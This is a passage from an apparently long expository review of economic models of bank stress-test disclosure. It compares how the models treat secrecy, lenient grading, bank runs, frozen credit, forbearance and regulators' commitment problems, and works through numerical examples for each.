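Whatever the rule, investors have to trust the regulator to apply it. Once investors pay for a passing grade, the regulator would like to pass more banks. If banks insure one another directly and a passing group is worth exactly 1 on average, cheating fails because adding another weak bank leaves the group with too little money to honour its agreements. But if strong banks have demanded an average of 1.14, the regulator can add weak banks until the average drops to 1 without leaving any bank short. Strong banks that foresee this will not take part. Goldstein and Leitner suggest that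 the regulator guarantee the promised payments or provide convincing evidence of each group's average.

### Tests that make banks invest alike

In the models discussed so far, banks cannot change their investments in response to the test. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), a preliminary draft, lets banks choose their investments knowing what the regulator's model will recognise. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024 as *Stress Tests and Model Monoculture*.

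In the 2017 model, the economy can end up in one of two states. Mainstream projects pay off only in the first and diversifying projects only in the second, so risk-averse investors want some of each. The stress test can identify mainstream banks but cannot tell diversifying banks from bad ones, whose projects never pay off. Dogra and Rhee justify this assumption with the American test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies. The regulator's model overestimated house prices and underestimated how many borrowers would default, and the test failed to detect that the companies were in danger.

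Once banks have made their investments, publishing stress test results never reduces total welfare. It makes no difference when there are few bad banks. When there are many, it helps mainstream banks raise money and diverts money away from bad ones. But banks that expect publication will choose mainstream projects so that investors don't mistake them for bad banks. This leaves the economy with too little to consume if the second state occurs.

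Suppose the first state has a 60 percent chance. In the model, the ideal mix is 60 mainstream banks and 40 diversifying ones. Suppose expected disclosure has shifted the actual mix to 66 and 34, and some bad banks then join these 100. The table shows how much investors who know the test results would pay for a bond that promises 1 if the issuing bank's project succeeds.

| Bad banks per 100 others | Bond of a bank that passes | Bond of a bank that fails |
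|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

With no bad banks, failing the test proves that a bank is diversifying. Such banks are scarce, so investors pay more for their bonds, and disclosure therefore encourages banks to diversify. With more than 10 bad banks, failing lowers the price of a bank's bonds, so disclosure discourages diversification. Dogra and Rhee therefore find that a regulator choosing its policy in advance should disclose when there are very few bad banks, stay silent when there are more, and disclose again when there are so many that the benefit of screening them out exceeds the harm to diversification. If each bank in the example has to raise 0.5 to finish its project, disclosure has no direct benefit until there are more than 46 bad banks per 100 others, so the range in which the regulator should stay silent extends at least that far.

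This policy looks quite different from Goldstein and Leitner's, although in both models the regulator discloses something in a severe crisis. The conflict is mild in very good times, because disclosure is often harmless then in Goldstein and Leitner's model. The policies do conflict in moderately bad times, when a regulator who thinks investors have lost confidence in the average bank would publish a partial result, and one who worries about what banks will buy next year would stay silent. The second concern matters more when the regulator tests banks every year, because they have time to adapt, than when it runs a single emergency test on loans they have already made.

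Silence in moderately bad times would be hard to maintain. Once banks have chosen their projects, the regulator can only gain by publishing, so it has a reason to break a promise to stay silent. Silence would also conflict with the American law that requires publication. Hiding the test's model would not clearly help, because that kind of secrecy, which Leitner and Williams studied, can also deter banks from useful investments.

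Dogra and Rhee also suggest making the test less exact. If some bad banks pass, those that fail are better on average, so a diversifying bank suffers less if it fails the test. The regulator can then publish results every year without pushing banks so strongly towards the same projects. Goldstein and Leitner also favour a lenient test in bad times, but to help the weak banks that pass.

Dogra and Rhee's result is simplest under a particular assumption about how much investors dislike risk. If investors dislike risk less than this, banks' expectations can become self-fulfilling. When few banks diversify, a failing bank is probably a bad one, so investors refuse to fund it and few banks want to diversify. The main result still holds in a modified form. Adding fire sales to the model strengthens the result, because banks choosing projects ignore the harm their forced sales would do to other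 banks. Diversification is then worth more to the economy, so the regulator should disclose even less often.

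## Models that favour less disclosure when the whole system is at risk

In the model of Orlov and colleagues, where fire sales are the main danger, the regulator pools the banks when the risk to the whole system is high and issues an order that every bank must obey. Apart from this order, the policy looks like the opposite of the one Bouvard and colleagues recommend, which is silence in good times and disclosure in bad times.

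### Treating strong banks as if they might be weak

In the 2017 and 2018 versions of the model, Orlov and colleagues combine pooling with a requirement that all banks hold liquidity they can use if a fire sale begins. When banks differ in strength, the weak ones determine how much the test can reveal, and the strong ones often have to hold more capital than they need.

This kind of pooling does not support lenient tests, because the regulator makes strong banks take the precautions that weak banks need. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, the regulator also hides which banks are weak, but does so by passing some of them so that investors treat them as well as they treat strong banks.

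In *The Design of Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz (2023) favour a single test that is strict in the same way, failing some strong banks to limit the stigma of failure.

A simple example shows how much stigma can cost a bank's owners. Suppose six strong banks are worth 12 each, four weak banks are worth 6 each, and every bank that fails the stress test must raise 3 by selling new shares. If only the weak banks fail, investors know each is worth 6 and demand a third of it. If two strong banks also fail, the average failing bank is worth 8, and investors accept 27 percent. Compared with the first case, the owners of each weak bank gain about 0.55, and the owners of each failing strong bank lose about 1.1.

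Orlov and colleagues find that a sequence of measures works better than any single test. Under conditions they describe as natural, the regulator should first have banks recapitalise as a precaution and then run a test that fails only the weak ones. They compare this sequence with the American rescue programme of 2008 and the stress test of 2009. Zryumov writes in his *Research Statement* that two successive tests can achieve the best possible outcome when markets have limited liquidity, and he uses this result to justify the Federal Reserve's decision to test banks twice in 2020.

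The second step of the sequence reveals exactly which banks are weak. This is plausibly because banks with new capital can withstand the stigma of failing, so the regulator no longer needs to reduce that stigma by failing strong banks too. If so, the disagreement with Bouvard and colleagues is partly about timing. In both models the regulator identifies the weak banks during a crisis, but in this one the banks receive new capital first.

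The policies differ because the regulators have different powers. In Bouvard and colleagues' model, the regulator can stop a general run only by choosing whether to publish or stay silent. Orlov and colleagues' regulator can also impose capital requirements. If banks can't raise the capital and the state won't provide it, the regulator can't start by recapitalising them, and there is much less reason to hide the weak banks until later.

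### Runs and frozen credit

A bank that avoids a run by its existing creditors may still be unable to borrow for new investments. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) studies a government that has to worry about both problems. Economists call the bad assets that cause adverse selection "lemons".

Suppose creditors have put 1 into each bank and can either withdraw it early or wait for 1.5. A strong bank's existing assets will be worth 6 and a weak bank's only 1. A bank that has to sell its assets early gets half their value.

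A creditor who expects everyone else to run gets 1 from a strong bank and 0.5 from a weak one if she also runs, or 1.5 from a strong bank and nothing from a weak one if she waits. She should therefore wait only if the bank is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues assume that creditors run whenever a run is possible, so they run on any bank that is less likely than that to be strong.

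Each bank that survives can borrow 0.8 for a project that has a one in five chance of paying 5. The project pays 1 on average, a gain of 0.2. A strong bank can repay the loan from its other assets even if the project fails, so it will promise to repay at most 1. A weak bank can repay only if the project succeeds. Lenders who can't tell the two apart will accept a promise of 1 only if at least 75 percent of borrowers are strong. If the share is lower, lenders demand a higher repayment, the strong banks stop borrowing, and only weak banks invest.

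So a bank that seems 60 percent likely to be strong is safe from a run but faces a frozen credit market. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues consider this order realistic because credit markets tend to freeze before runs begin.

The government can reopen the credit market by exposing weak banks until 75 percent of the remaining banks are strong. Or it can choose the test that helps as many strong banks as possible to borrow without causing avoidable runs. A run on a weak bank destroys 0.5 of asset value and a project worth 0.2, while a strong bank that stops borrowing loses only the project. The table shows the total losses for 100 banks.

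| Strong banks out of 100 | Silence | Reopening the credit market | Avoiding runs where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 14 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 60 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| 50 | 10 | 23.3 | 10 |
| 40 | 170 (run on every bank) | 32.7 | 22 |

With 60 strong banks and 40 weak ones, the run-avoiding test gives a high grade to 30 strong banks and 10 weak ones, and a low grade to the other 30 strong banks and 30 weak ones. The high group is 75 percent strong and can borrow, while the low group is 50 percent strong and can at least keep its creditors. Exposing 20 weak banks instead would let all 60 strong banks invest, but the losses from the 20 runs would exceed the value of the extra investment.

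If 50 of 100 banks are strong, the government reveals nothing, because giving any group of banks a low grade would cause a run on that group. If only 40 are strong, revealing nothing would cause a run on all the banks, so the government exposes 20 weak banks to save the other 80.

The best amount of disclosure therefore rises and falls as conditions worsen. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues measure disclosure by how far the results spread out investors' beliefs about individual banks, as a share of the spread under full disclosure. The best test discloses nothing with 80 strong banks, about 6 percent with 60, nothing with 50 and about 17 percent with 40.

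The new lenders explain why this model differs from Bouvard and colleagues', in which silence does no harm until it causes a general run. New lenders need more reassurance than existing creditors, so the government has a reason to disclose well before a run is likely. As a general run gets closer, even a mildly bad grade becomes dangerous, and the government has to disclose less. In both models, the government should expose weak banks once silence would cause a general run.

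The advice to stay silent when 50 of the 100 banks are strong is risky, because the banks have no margin of safety. If the government has misjudged the creditors and they run on every bank, the loss is 195 instead of 10. Naming 20 weak banks leads to a loss of 24 and raises the strong share of the other 80 to 62.5 percent. If creditors would stay in those 80 banks, naming the 20 is better than silence whenever silence has more than about an 8 percent chance of causing a general run. The loss from a general run is so large partly because the model assumes that even strong banks sell all their assets in a run. If they sold only enough to repay their creditors, the threshold would be about 16 percent.

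Governments also find it hard to keep stress test results secret. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues argue that a government that wants to withhold information is better off not producing it, so they model limited disclosure as a less informative test rather than as a decision to withhold results.

### The cost of a run and who pays for it

The choice between the two tests depends on how much value a run destroys. Suppose a run on a weak bank destroyed less than 0.1 of asset value instead of 0.5, while the bank's creditors still recovered 0.5. With 60 strong banks, the 20 runs would cost less than 6 in total, and the government should reopen the credit market. *Optimal Stress Tests and Liquidation Cost* (2020) reports a similar result in another model of bank runs, where the best test discloses everything when a bank can liquidate its long-term assets cheaply and only part of the information when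 liquidation is expensive.

Fire sales make liquidation more expensive in a crisis, so on this argument the regulator should disclose less. In Bouvard and colleagues' model, higher liquidation costs are instead a reason to disclose sooner, because they bring a general run closer. They do not make the run more damaging, because if all investors withdraw, they get their money back. In *Runs versus Lemons*, higher liquidation costs make a run more damaging, but they also make creditors slightly less eager to run, because creditors would recover less from a weak bank. If banks lost 60 percent of their assets' value in a forced sale instead of 50 percent, creditors would stay in a bank that was only 44 percent likely to be strong.

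A regulator who expects liquidation costs to rise therefore has to decide which effect matters more. The first model is the better guide if creditors mainly fear being the last to withdraw, and the second is better if they are already calm but a bad grade would force a bank to sell its assets in a hurry.

A fiscal backstop can reverse the advice to reveal less in order to avoid runs. If 60 of the 100 banks are strong, the government could expose 20 weak ones and guarantee their creditors, so that nobody runs and all 100 banks invest. Each weak bank has an 80 percent chance of leaving a shortfall of 0.5, so the government expects to pay 8. The more revealing test is better as long as raising this money through taxes costs the economy less than 6. A government that doesn't know how many banks are weak takes a bigger risk, because the test may expose more of them than the government can afford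 to guarantee.

The first step in Orlov and colleagues' sequence is to force banks to raise capital. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues do not let the government do this in their model. They argue that it would help only by making strong banks subsidise weak ones, and that ordering strong banks to guarantee the weak banks' creditors would be simpler and cheaper. But their model has no fire sales. If one bank's forced sales can damage another, extra capital in strong banks also protects the system.

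### Giving creditors no reason to look

In the models above, creditors learn about individual banks only from the regulator. In practice, they can also investigate banks themselves. Gorton and Ordoñez (2016) argue in *Fighting Crises* that a central bank should try to stop creditors from wanting to investigate.

Their argument depends on the unusual view that people who hold a bank's short-term debt normally don't ask what backs it, which lets good and bad assets support the same amount of lending. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, claim more broadly that banks need opacity to produce such debt at all, and that lawmakers misunderstand this because they expect markets to be transparent.

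Suppose a bank invests 100 from a depositor in a project that succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the project fails, the depositor takes a share of another of the bank's assets, such as a mortgage, which is either good or worthless. She can pay 2 to find out which before deciding whether to leave her money in the bank.

The inspection saves her money only if the asset is worthless and the project would have failed. She therefore does not inspect as long as

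(1 − p)(1 − q)K < γ

where p is the chance that the asset is good, q is the chance that the project succeeds, K is the amount invested and γ is the cost of inspecting. If p is 95 percent, inspecting saves her 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 on average, which is less than the 2 it costs. If house prices fall and p drops to 80 percent, it saves her 4. She now inspects, and withdraws if the asset is worthless.

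Gorton and Ordoñez call this inspection a run, though their depositor demands to see the money, not to withdraw it as in Diamond's example. The bank can discourage her from inspecting by investing only 50, which cuts the saving to 2, but then it gives up half the project.

A central bank can instead raise the average quality of banks' assets by lending them government bonds and taking their doubtful assets as collateral. Suppose that in the crisis 50 banks have assets with a 75 percent chance of being good, and the other 50 have assets with an 85 percent chance. If 40 banks in the first group swap their assets for bonds that are certain to pay, the average across all 100 banks rises from 80 to 90 percent. Inspecting would then save a depositor only 2, so she gains nothing by it and leaves her money in the bank.

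This works only if nobody knows which banks borrowed. If the central bank published their names, depositors would see that the other 60 banks averaged about 83 percent. Inspecting one of those would save them 3.3, so they would inspect all 60. Secrecy lets bonds in 40 banks protect all 100, so the government has to issue fewer bonds and the taxes that back them do less harm.

A borrowing bank might want to tell its depositor that it holds a safe bond, but doing so would also reveal that its own asset was poor. Because weakness tends to persist, the bank would then find it harder to raise money later. The policy cannot work without this stigma, which keeps borrowers quiet. In Orlov and colleagues' model, by contrast, stigma is an obstacle because it makes failing a test more damaging.

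In *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2020), the central bank's main instrument is the haircut, the discount it applies to the assets it takes as collateral. A larger haircut makes borrowing from the central bank attractive only to banks with worse assets, so fewer banks borrow. The best haircut brings in just enough banks to stop depositors from inspecting banks.

### What secrecy needs in order to work

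In Bouvard and colleagues' model, the policy would fail if the central bank offered too little money, because investors leave without inspecting their own bank if banks look weak on average. Ignorance calms depositors in Gorton and Ordoñez's model because each bank has only one depositor, who never has to worry about what others will do. If lenders prefer to leave before investigating, secrecy can preserve confidence but cannot restore it on its own.

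Even in this model, silence without lending doesn't solve the problem, because depositors inspect the banks themselves. Suppose each fully funded project adds 25 to the economy, and the regulator could publish every bank's asset quality at no cost. The 80 banks with good assets would keep their funding, for a total gain of 2,000. If depositors paid for their own inspections instead, the same 80 banks would survive, but the cost of inspecting would reduce the gain to 1,800. Secret lending would fund all 100 projects and produce 2,500, minus the damage done by the taxes that back the bonds. Secret lending is therefore better than a free public test only if that damage is less than 500.

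Gorton and Ordoñez discuss the names of banks that borrow in an emergency, which a regulator could keep secret while still publishing stress test results. But detailed results could undermine that secrecy by giving depositors for free what they would otherwise have to pay 2 to learn. A regulator might instead publish the condition of the whole system without identifying individual banks' results, which would help if the lending had already raised the average enough.

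Private clearing houses lent secretly to banks in panics before the Federal Reserve existed. Secret lending has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. In an article from the American Economic Association, Ordoñez accepts that banks may take bigger risks if nobody will find out that they needed help, and that politicians may misuse public money. He would rather correct those incentives directly than give up secrecy. Secrecy makes that harder, because outsiders who might notice the abuse cannot see who received the money.

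### How precise a published result should be

A regulator that must publish its stress test results can still choose how precise to make the test. Moreno and Takalo (2024), in *Stress tests and efficient stable banking*, argue that how precise the test should be depends on how much competition banks face and on what the authorities can do with a bank that fails.

An imprecise test can do less harm than a precise one because a bad result changes investors' beliefs less. Suppose investors think 80 percent of banks are sound and will fund any bank they consider at least 60 percent likely to be sound. If the test is right 60 percent of the time, a bank with a bad result is still 73 percent likely to be sound, so investors fund it. If the test is right 90 percent of the time, that likelihood falls to 31 percent and the bank loses its funding.

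If banks have market power, Moreno and Takalo generally prefer a test vague enough to let banks raise money even after bad news. They would make it precise only if the authorities can deal effectively with failing banks, for example by recapitalising them with public money. This agrees with *Runs versus Lemons*, although Moreno and Takalo also consider how a test changes the risks banks take beforehand.

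Competition changes the answer because banks then gamble on a good test result. They choose risky assets so that they can credibly offer investors high returns, and they take more risk when the test is more precise. But a precise test also helps investors tell solvent banks from insolvent ones. Moreno and Takalo therefore favour precision if it increases risk-taking only a little, and more opacity if it increases risk-taking a lot, especially where bank failures seriously harm society.

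The benefit of a precise test also depends on what investors can already see. If they can see how risky a bank's assets are, they can charge a risky bank more for its funding, and the test may replace some of that discipline. If they cannot, a precise test gives the bank a reason to be careful. Moreno and Takalo suggest that outsiders could have seen the risks at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, while few knew what was on Credit Suisse's books.

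They also warn that publication calms investors only if the news is better than expected. The basic version of Bouvard and colleagues' model avoids this problem because investors already know how many banks are strong. The problem arises in another version they study, where only the regulator knows this and investors take disclosure itself as a sign that the system is weak. In a real crisis, a bad surprise about the whole system could start the general run that the regulator hoped to prevent.

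If investors are already very pessimistic, the argument for vagueness no longer holds. Suppose they think only half of the banks are sound and would fund none without a test. Half of the banks pass under either of the two tests above, and investors fund those that pass. With the precise test, 90 percent of the funded banks are sound, compared with 60 percent with the imprecise one. Moreno and Takalo think the American test of 2009 succeeded partly because investors were already assuming the worst, and partly because public money was available to recapitalise banks that failed it.

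## Why regulators go soft or silent when times turn bad

Even a regulator that knows the best disclosure rule and wants only what is best for the economy may break that rule, because doing so can do some good once a crisis arrives. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, the regulator wants to pass more banks once investors trust its grades, and in Dogra and Rhee's, it wants to publish results that it had promised to withhold.

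### When publishing results announces bad times

In the general-run model, Bouvard and colleagues advise the regulator to stay silent when most banks are strong and to publish each bank's results when too few are. Investors who know this rule can infer from publication alone, whatever the results, that the banking system is in trouble. This does no harm if they already know p, the share of strong banks, but it matters a great deal if only the regulator knows it.

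As before, strong banks return 9 percent, weak ones return 1 percent, and investors stay in a bank only if they expect at least 6 percent. Every value of p is equally likely, so investors with no information expect half the banks to be strong. They therefore expect the average bank to return 5 percent, which is too little for them to stay.

Now suppose the regulator can bind itself to disclose only when p is below a threshold, pC. Investors who hear nothing then know that p is above pC, and they expect the average bank to return μ + pC × Δη. The regulator can stay silent most often by setting this equal to the return investors require, c/2:

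pC = (c/2 − μ)/Δη = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25

When investors knew p, the threshold was 0.625. The regulator can now stay silent through much worse times because investors cannot distinguish a system in which 30 percent of banks are strong from one in which 90 percent are. Pooling good times with bad ones protects banks in bad times, much as pooling strong banks with weak ones protects the weak banks. Averaged over all values of p, the policy yields 0.048, slightly more than the 0.046 the regulator can achieve when investors know p.

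But suppose p turns out to be 0.2. The rule requires the regulator to disclose, which would cause runs on 80 percent of the banks. If the regulator stayed silent, investors would believe that p was above 0.25 and leave their money in every bank.

| Share of strong banks (p) | Total return if the regulator discloses | Total return if it stays silent and investors trust the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
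| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

If the regulator breaks the rule, it gains what the weak banks earn by surviving, so it is most tempted to do so when nearly all the banks are weak.

If investors expect the regulator to stay silent whatever happens, silence doesn't reassure them, and they run on every bank. The regulator can then save the strong banks only by disclosing. In their 2012 draft, Bouvard and colleagues conclude that a regulator that can't commit always discloses if μ is below c/2, even when 90 percent of banks are strong. The average return falls from 0.048 to 0.045.

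If μ is higher, say 0.07, investors will stay even when they know nothing about p, so the regulator can remain silent at all times. But it may also end up disclosing at all times, if investors would take any silence as proof that p is very low. Which happens depends on what investors expect.

### Why the published article warns of too much silence

The emphasis is different in the 2015 *Journal of Finance* article, where Bouvard and colleagues warn of "excess opacity", which makes a system-wide crisis more likely. The regulator still cannot commit, but investors now know something about p. In the main case, they receive fairly precise but imperfect information about the shock to the banking system.

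This information makes silence believable again in some cases. When p is very low, most investors have noticed, and the regulator discloses because silence would not stop them from running. When p is only somewhat low, investors are unsure, and they take silence as a good sign because they know the regulator would disclose in worse times. The regulator therefore discloses once p falls below a threshold, as it should.

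The regulator switches away from silence too late. Each extra bad state in which it stays silent makes silence weaker evidence that the banks are healthy. In the simpler example, if the regulator were silent whenever p was above 0.4, investors who heard nothing would expect a return of 6.6 percent from the average bank. Lowering that threshold to 0.1 would reduce the expected return to 5.4 percent, and investors would run. A regulator choosing a rule in advance would take this into account, but one already facing a low p treats investors' interpretation of silence as fixed and considers only whether silence will work today.

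The two versions identify the same cause but different symptoms, depending on how much investors know. If investors know very little about p, the regulator may be unable to vary its policy with conditions, as in the draft. The 2015 result is the better guide to most real crises, since investors can watch share prices and read the news even though they cannot inspect a bank's loans.

In the draft, Bouvard and colleagues also expect regulators to hold back information early in a crisis, hoping for a quick recovery, and to release it once the bad news is spreading anyway. This pattern would be hard to use as evidence of a broken promise, because a regulator following the best possible rule would also be silent at first and disclose later. An observer would have to show that the regulator waited too long.

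### Passing weak banks to keep them lending

In Bouvard and colleagues' model, the regulator can withhold results but cannot falsify them. Running a lenient test falls somewhere between withholding and falsifying. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2020) offers a reason for lenient tests that doesn't involve bank runs. Banks use each test to judge how strict the next one will be, and they adjust their lending accordingly.

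In their model, one bank takes two tests. It enters the first with a risky loan on its books. Before the second, it chooses between making another risky loan and buying a safe asset. At each test the regulator finds out whether a risky loan is good or bad, then either passes the bank or fails it. If the bank fails, the regulator orders it to raise capital, which is costly for the bank's owners because they must give new investors a share of the bank. A bank that expects to fail the second test may therefore prefer the safe asset.

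The bank does not know what kind of regulator it faces. A lenient regulator passes every bank, a strict one fails every bank, and a strategic one weighs the harm a bank's collapse would do against the cost of tying up capital and losing loans. Shapiro and Zeng suggest that real banks are uncertain about their regulator's type partly because lobbying or an approaching election can change how much a government wants banks to lend.

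At the second test, the strategic regulator has no reputation left to protect, so it passes good loans and fails bad ones. At the first test, it also considers what the bank will infer from the result.

Suppose the bank thinks the regulator is lenient with 20 percent probability, strict with 20 percent and strategic with 60 percent, and suppose half of all risky loans are bad. If the bank expects a strategic regulator to grade accurately, a fail raises its estimate of the chance that the regulator is strict to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 40 percent. If the bank is willing to keep lending with a 40 percent chance of facing a strict regulator, a strategic regulator can fail a bad loan without discouraging the next one, so it grades accurately, as the bank expected.

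If the bank instead expects a strategic regulator to pass everything, a single fail convinces it that the regulator is strict, and it buys the safe asset. A strategic regulator that wants more lending will then pass a bad loan to avoid this, so the bank's expectation is again correct, and the same economy can sustain either accurate grading or leniency.

Passing a bank with a bad loan can hurt society in the first round but bring a larger gain in the second. Suppose the loan has a 20 percent chance of making the bank fail, and failure would cost society 0.5. A bank ordered to raise capital succeeds 80 percent of the time, and that capital would earn an extra 0.05 if invested elsewhere. Passing the bank then costs society 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05) = 0.04. But if a bank is worth 0.33 to society when it lends in the second round and 0.10 when it buys the safe asset, passing it also brings a later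 gain of about 0.17, after allowing for the greater chance that it fails before then. The regulator would pass the bank even if it cared only a quarter as much about the second round as about the first.

Accurate grading could have achieved everything this leniency achieves, because a bank that expected accurate grades would have kept lending after a fail. Shapiro and Zeng prove that whenever lenient and accurate grading are both possible outcomes, society does better with accurate grading. But leniency can be the only possible outcome when even an accurate fail would make the bank stop lending and the regulator cares enough about the future.

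Regulators can also become too tough. A regulator that wants less risk may fail a bank with a good loan to show that it is not lenient. If the bank expects a strategic regulator to fail everyone, it will take a pass as proof that the regulator is lenient and respond by taking more risk, which gives the regulator a reason to fail it. If the bank instead expects accurate grades, then after a pass it will put the chance that the regulator is lenient at a little under 40 percent. That may not be enough to tempt the bank into another risky loan, in which case the regulator can pass good loans without encouraging more risk.

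In the published version, Shapiro and Zeng (2024) still find that regulators may run softer tests to encourage lending or tougher ones to reduce risk. They attribute the resulting losses to tests that lose credibility or become self-fulfilling, and add that banks may distort their lending in anticipation of the test.

### What carries over to a recession

Shapiro and Zeng intended the model for annual stress tests in calm times, when a bad result is unlikely to start a run. In the model, all of the bank's deposits are insured and there are no booms or recessions, so applying it to a downturn takes some care.

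One result carries over fairly directly, which is that tests become less informative when capital is harder to raise, because failing a bank is then less likely to make it stronger. If a bank ordered to raise capital in the first round succeeded only 40 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, the loss from passing the bad loan would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. The regulator would then be lenient even if it gave the second round only about a ninth as much weight as the first. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also predict less informative tests when a government has little money to support banks, but in their model the government chooses such a test openly and in advance, to avoid runs.

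The claim that scarce capital makes tests softer in a recession is an inference, and it holds only if the regulator wants more lending. If the regulator is more worried about risk, scarcity makes it tougher, because failing a good bank does less harm when the bank probably can't raise the capital anyway. A recession could push the regulator either way, because extra lending may be worth more when businesses are struggling to borrow, but new loans are also more likely to go bad.

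Bank failures also do more damage in a crisis, which makes leniency more harmful. If a failure in the first round caused a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, the loss from passing the bad loan would be 0.06 even with capital available only 40 percent of the time, compared with the original 0.04. Shapiro and Zeng find that a regulator tempted to be soft will test a bank more accurately if its failure would do more harm. The case for expecting leniency is therefore strongest in a weak economy where banks can't easily raise capital but nobody expects one to collapse and bring down others.

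Europe in 2016 roughly fits this description, and Shapiro and Zeng suggest that the wish to encourage lending may explain that year's stress test. The European authorities removed the pass mark, tested about half as many banks as before and used a milder scenario than American and British regulators did. The test identified only one bank as short of capital, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which had already failed the 2014 test. The press later revealed that the authorities had made an exception to the rules, which improved Deutsche Bank's result. This is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that the test increased lending or that the authorities intended it to. Supervisors might also go easy on banks to protect their own country's industry or to avoid embarrassment.

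### When one failure casts doubt on the regulator

A regulator may also knowingly leave an unsound bank open, which is called forbearance, to protect confidence in its judgement of the other banks. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) studies a regulator that decides which banks may open and later audits them.

Depositors in this model have no insurance and cannot judge a bank for themselves, so they rely on the regulator to keep unsound banks out. Neither they nor the regulator knows how competent it is at this. Suppose 90 percent of the banks that a competent regulator approves are sound, compared with 50 percent for an incompetent one, and depositors start out 80 percent sure that the regulator is competent. A new bank is then 82 percent likely to be sound. If the regulator closes one of its banks as unsound, depositors become only 44 percent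 sure of its competence, and the next bank is 68 percent likely to be sound. If depositors insist on at least 70 percent, they will refuse to fund it. One bank's closure can therefore cut off funding to another because they share a regulator, even if they do not lend to each other or own similar assets.

Suppose closing the unsound bank would recover 0.9 for each dollar invested, while leaving it open would recover 0.8 on average. If the next bank would add more than 0.1 to the economy, a regulator that can keep the audit secret does better by leaving the unsound bank open. It is protecting its reputation for the public's benefit, because depositors ignore the part of the gain from a bank's lending that goes to the banker and, in practice, to the businesses that borrow.

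The regulator's gain from forbearance depends on its reputation. If depositors are initially 95 percent sure that the regulator is competent, they will still think the next bank is 82 percent likely to be sound after it closes the unsound one, so it has no reason to hide anything. If its reputation is weak enough, depositors will desert the next bank whether the regulator closes the first one or it fails on its own later. Leaving the first bank open then helps only if that bank survives. If the chance of survival is 50 percent, the next bank would have to add more than 0.2 to justify leaving the first one open.

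Closing a bank can also reflect well on a regulator if competent regulators are much better than incompetent ones at finding problems. Suppose a competent regulator finds 90 percent of unsound banks and an incompetent one only 30 percent. After a closure, depositors are still 71 percent sure that the regulator is competent, and the next bank is 78 percent likely to be sound. A regulator with a reputation for thorough audits can therefore report bad news without losing depositors' confidence.

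A stress test may raise the same doubt about a regulator as a decision to let a bank open. If a bank that a regulator has supervised for years turns out to be badly short of capital, investors may wonder what else the regulator has missed. It is unclear whether a recession makes this worse. In a downturn, regulators can blame the economy for a bank's losses, so the losses are weaker evidence of poor supervision. Morrison and White think American regulators protected their reputation this way during the financial crisis. But a crisis that has already damaged trust in a regulator may leave it with the middling reputation that makes forbearance attractive.

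Regulators can hide forbearance more easily when the problem is also hidden in the bank's accounts. Gallemore, whose work Chicago Booth Review describes, points out that regulators have room not to intervene when a bank is slow to recognise expected loan losses. A stress test that estimates those losses removes some of that room, unless the regulator has made the test lenient too.

### Can a regulator tie its own hands?

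A law that requires publication every year deals with the first temptation. If results appear on schedule in good times and bad, investors learn nothing from the decision to publish. The resulting loss depends on how sound the banking system is. When only the regulator knows p, the return from permanent disclosure is about 6 percent lower than the return from the best rule if μ is 0.05, but more than a fifth lower if μ is 0.07.

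In Morrison and White's model, compulsory openness is most useful where trust in the regulator is low. Depositors are more willing to fund banks when they know that the regulator cannot secretly protect unsound ones. Where trust is high, the regulator closes unsound banks anyway, so openness makes no difference. Morrison and White prefer secrecy for a regulator with a middling reputation. A legislature might find this advice hard to follow, since it would have to let the regulator act secretly because of its reputation, which secrecy makes harder to check.

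Publication can also make banks less frank with their examiners. In Berlin (2015), *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, a bank knows whether it is weak, and the regulator wants it to admit this. If the regulator keeps what it learns confidential, it can reward candour by sometimes excusing a weak bank from raising capital. Suppose it orders a bank that claims to be strong to raise capital only if it catches the bank lying, and it catches 70 percent of liars. A weak bank that lies escapes 30 percent of the time, so the regulator must excuse honest weak banks at least that often. Investors know this and charge banks more for funding. A regulator that publishes everything avoids this forbearance but gives up the bank's candour, and ends up requiring too much capital from strong banks. Berlin finds that disclosure is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's own model is inaccurate,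 because a regulator that kept results confidential would then catch fewer liars and have to excuse more weak banks to get the truth.

Requiring regulators to publish stress test results does not stop them from being lenient, and may encourage it. A regulator that can no longer suppress bad results can still produce fewer of them by running an easier test. A publication requirement therefore needs to be paired with some constraint on the test itself.

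An independent body could run the test. In the Smith School of Business article, Chaigneau compares the problem with that of central banks, which used to promise low inflation and then face pressure to cut interest rates to boost growth. Independence from politicians made their promises more believable, and he thinks it could do the same for disclosure. Bouvard and colleagues cite Ireland, whose banks passed the European test of 2010. A year later, tests run largely by outside advisers found that they needed €24 billion.

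Independence removes political pressure, but the regulators in these models break their rules even without such pressure. Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023), in *Bank Stress Testing*, looked for signs that banks had captured the American tests and concluded that the tests had served the public interest. That finding does not rule out a well-meant decision to stay silent or go easy. An independent body that wants to save as many banks as possible today would face the same temptation as Bouvard and colleagues' regulator. To resist it, the body would have to care more about keeping to its rule than about saving those banks. One clear advantage of an outside tester is that it did not supervise the banks, so it has no past judgements to defend. Its bad news might still damage the supervisor's reputation, but investors could rely on the tester's opinion of the remaining banks instead.

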